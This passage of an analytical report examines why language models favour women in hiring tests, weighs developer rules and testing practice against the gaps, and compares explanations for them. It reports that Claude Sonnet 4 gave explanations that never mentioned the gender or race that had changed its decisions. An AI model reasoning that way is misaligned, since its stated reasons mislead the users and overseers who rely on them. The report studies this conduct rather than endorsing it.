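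This is the name-swap standard in its strictest form. It has no minimum size and applies in both directions, so a half-point bonus for Maria would break it too. It also applies to single decisions. A model whose answers changed with the name equally often in each direction, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's did, would have no selection gap and would still break the rule. (Gemini is Google's model, so OpenAI's rule doesn't bind it.)

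An employer's instruction to favour women would not excuse a gap either, unless the law or the context required one. Any OpenAI model that followed such an instruction from its user in the PNAS study broke its developer's rule.

OpenAI also briefly covers stereotypes, saying that when a user asks what to ask "my nurse" before a procedure, the model should not refer to the nurse as "her". OpenAI thus rejects workforce statistics as a guide to an unknown person's gender. Matching those statistics was one of the two targets that Ganguli and colleagues could steer models towards.

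At least one recent gap departs from this standard. In the PNAS study, GPT-5.4, which came out after the October 2025 text, recommended higher pay for women when names indicated gender and the occupation had a wide real pay gap. Neither the law nor the task required this. GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable average gap in the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, so the same company's models can meet the target on average in one task and miss it in another.

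Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is harder to apply because, unlike OpenAI's example, it does not settle the matter. It lists "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "protection of vulnerable groups", in no particular order, among the values Claude must weigh when they conflict. Someone could argue that a small advantage for women serves the second value. I find that reading strained, because identical résumés give a model no sign that either applicant needs protection, and the same list includes the rule of law.

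The constitution's explicit ban on helping with illegal discrimination concerns discrimination against users. In hiring, the user is normally the recruiter, and the applicant is a third party. Anthropic still wants Claude to consider third parties, and compares it to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Anthropic also holds unrequested behaviour to a higher standard than requested behaviour, which counts against a preference for women that nobody asked for.

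Two other passages apply well to hiring, though Anthropic wrote neither with hiring in mind. In one, Anthropic describes Claude's responses as closer to policies than to individual choices, because so many people send it similar requests. A bias too small to matter for one applicant therefore becomes a policy when a model applies it to a million. In the other, Anthropic says it wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect what drives its behaviour. Karvonen and Marks found that Claude Sonnet 4 never mentioned race or gender when explaining decisions that had changed with them. Judged by the 2026 text, which is newer than the model, those explanations are a clearer failure than the gap.

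Google's published guidance is much less specific. *AI and ML ethics and safety*, a Google page for developers of machine-learning systems, calls for "equitable outcomes for all user groups". This is advice to developers, not a rule for Google's own Gemini, and "equitable outcomes" could mean equal selection rates, equal error rates or something else. A gap in a Gemini model may be unfair or illegal, but this page is too vague to show that the gap departs from what Google intended.

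Timing matters for all these judgements. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in the tests by Gao and colleagues, but it was released in 2024, almost two years before the constitution. A norm written in 2026 can show that Anthropic would object to such a gap now, but we would need evidence from 2024 to know whether it objected then.

### Whether developers' tests would find the gap

Developers have given reasons to expect them to report a gap if they find one. In the preface to Claude's constitution, quoted in the blog post *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026* (2026), Anthropic promises to be open about behaviour that departs from its intentions, for example in system cards, the testing reports that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives fairness as one reason for making the Spec public, because people need to be able to question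 how a model treats them.

Some of the usual tests would miss a selection gap. In 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5 both reported results on BBQ, which counts "unknown" as the right answer to ambiguous questions. But a recruiter who asks a model for the better of two candidates won't accept that answer. In *JobFair*, Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude models once scored 0 for bias on BBQ because they weren't answering the questions.

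Tests of fairness towards users change the name of the person talking to the chatbot, so they don't measure how a screening tool treats job applicants, who aren't part of the conversation.

OpenAI also tests its models against the Spec and has published the prompts, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A test of this kind can catch a model that marks Maria down every time. It would need a great many name swaps to detect gaps as small as the recent ones. GLM-5.1 favoured women by 0.67 points in the yes-or-no test, and its answer changed with the name in 5.7 per cent of pairs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like that, a developer would need about

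*7.84 × 0.057 / 0.0067² ≈ 10,000 pairs*

where 7.84 is the usual constant for a test at the 5 per cent level. Ten thousand pairs are cheap for a company that trains such models, so cost does not explain leaving the test out.

Anthropic has run a suitable test at least once. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude 2 to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied only their age, race and gender. Without any corrective instruction, the model favoured women and non-White people in some settings. A developer could use the same method on résumés to detect a selection gap, and publish the result for each new model.

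### Overcorrection

*JobFair* was one of the earliest papers to state the overcorrection view. Wang and colleagues describe their results as "reverse gender hiring bias and overdebiasing". The second term implies that developers tried to remove a bias and went too far. Their evidence shows the gap but not how it arose, because they tested ten finished models and no base models.

The comparisons with base models support part of the overcorrection account, because post-training increased women's absolute advantage. But overcorrection in the literal sense requires a starting point that favoured men, and on hiring the base models already slightly favoured women.

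Developers may still have caused the preference for women in hiring indirectly, by correcting something else, such as the shortage of women in a model's stories or its willingness to repeat sexist claims. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues planted bias in preference labels and showed that this kind of spread can happen. In OLMo 3, however, post-training put more women in the stories without strengthening the preference for them in hiring, though the two results come from models of different sizes.

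In *JobFair*, Wang and colleagues also measured the gap after cutting each résumé to roughly 10, 40 and 60 per cent of its content. If training simply taught a model to favour women, the gap should be about the same however much information the model has about the candidate. For eight of the ten models, the gap did not change detectably with length, which fits that explanation. But the researchers used a very strict threshold (*p* < 0.0005), so they could have missed moderate changes.

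Claude 3 Sonnet was one of the two exceptions. If the logarithm in the paper's equation is the natural one, the fitted gap in that model's rankings is

*gap = 0.553 − 0.066 × ln(number of words)*

Women's lead was therefore about 0.07 places for a résumé of 1,400 words and 0.20 places for one of 200 words. The model relied more on gender when the résumé was shorter, as would be expected if it used gender to fill in missing information. But Wang, Shen and Thaler found that women had a smaller advantage when the work section was missing. A single bonus for women learned in training does not explain the results for all these models.

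### Unnoticed misalignment

Rozado judges models by whether they treat people equally, which he considers a human right, so on his view a gap would be a misalignment even if the developer had wanted it. He leaves open whether pretraining, post-training or something else produced the models' preference for women. He worries that "systemic misalignments may go unnoticed" before and after release while companies race to build more capable models.

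His position doesn't depend on what caused the preference, so it is easier to defend than the overcorrection explanation. OpenAI's own standard matches his, so if a current OpenAI model still has the preference he measured, that preference is a misalignment by both standards. The weaknesses of BBQ support his concern that routine testing could miss such a gap. But "unnoticed" is too strong for the whole industry, since Anthropic's own researchers reported a preference for women in 2023. Similar preferences kept appearing in later models, and the published evidence doesn't show whether developers tried to remove them and failed or gave the problem a low priority.

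### Maturing methods

Gao and colleagues are more optimistic. They hypothesize that early models reproduced the biases of their pretraining text, that post-training pushed the next generation towards favouring women and Black applicants, and that maturing methods are now bringing models towards neutrality.

The account's claim about recent models has some support, since the newest small models from Anthropic and OpenAI had much smaller gaps than their 2024 predecessors. The first step has much weaker support, because it rests on one 2023 model and no base models, and base models in other experiments did not favour men.

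Gao and colleagues also report that the models' race and gender gaps are correlated, and take this as a sign of a common alignment mechanism. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model to favour White names, was also the only one to favour men. But Claude 3 Haiku, which had by far the largest gender gap, had no detectable racial gap. If one mechanism produced both gaps, it had a much larger effect on gender than on race in that model.

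The apparent move toward neutrality may also be limited to certain tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both favoured women in Wang, Shen and Thaler's forced-choice tests, and the PNAS study found gaps within occupations in models from 2026. A stronger case for a general trend would require running the same forced-choice, scoring and pay tests on successive models from each company, with results for each occupation.

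### Old stereotypes under new preferences

Zhang and colleagues argue that current alignment methods may add new biases while failing to remove old ones. For example, they attribute GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for female politicians to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards responses people prefer. This is a guess, since they did not test the model without that training.

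The researchers also tested pairs in which both people had the same gender. The models behaved more neutrally on these, so the preferences were at least partly a response to gender rather than a general readiness to pick someone. The preferences also seem to have been shallow, since GPT-3.5-turbo usually changed its answer when the researchers reworded the question and added "both" and "neither" to the options. A forced choice can produce a preference that disappears when the model has a neutral way to answer.

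Later work supports this position better than the original experiment does, especially the stories generated by OLMo 7B and the occupation pattern in the PNAS study. The main evidence against it is Wang, Shen and Thaler's experiment, in which post-training made stereotypes matter less relative to qualifications. Stereotypes therefore do not persist equally in every task.

### Whether anyone intended the gap

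None of these positions requires a developer to have wanted women to have an advantage, and the public evidence suggests that developers did not want this. OpenAI's rule forbids such an advantage. In OLMo 3's safety data, the closest category that Wang, Shen and Thaler counted was examples arguing for a group's equal standing, which is different from preferring its members in hiring. Most of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested hired women slightly more often but suggested paying them less, a combination that a company trying to help women would be unlikely to design.

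This evidence is limited because companies rarely publish the instructions they give to the people who rate responses, and those instructions may differ from a public statement of principles. Developers may also have known about a gap and accepted it, in which case it was neither intended nor accidental.

A developer's intention has practical consequences in the United States under a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Its introduction objects to discrimination by sex and to manipulating how the sexes are represented in a model's output, among other practices. Its neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

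A developer who deliberately gave women a hidden bonus would probably break that principle. An accidental bonus might not, because the wording depends on intent. The order also contains no numerical test for a gender gap. Equal treatment of identical résumés easily fits its text, but the order could count against a developer who deliberately moved a model's stories about workers away from workforce statistics and towards parity.

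### Observations that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Test artefact | The gap disappears when the same model gets different names, prompts or documents, or a balanced order |
| Data skew | The base model already has the gap, and retraining it on altered pretraining text changes the gap |
| Post-training side effect | The gap appears or grows in post-training, and removing data meant for another purpose, such as safety, shrinks it |
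| Deliberate design | Internal instructions or reward rules favour women over equally qualified men |

More than one row can apply to the same model. Pretraining could create a weak preference that post-training then makes consistent. In that case, changing either stage would change the gap.

Outside researchers can check for a test artefact in any model they can query. To test for data skew or a side effect of post-training, they need the base model and the training data, which OLMo's developers publish but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not. Evidence of deliberate design would have to come from the company, a former employee or court-ordered disclosure.
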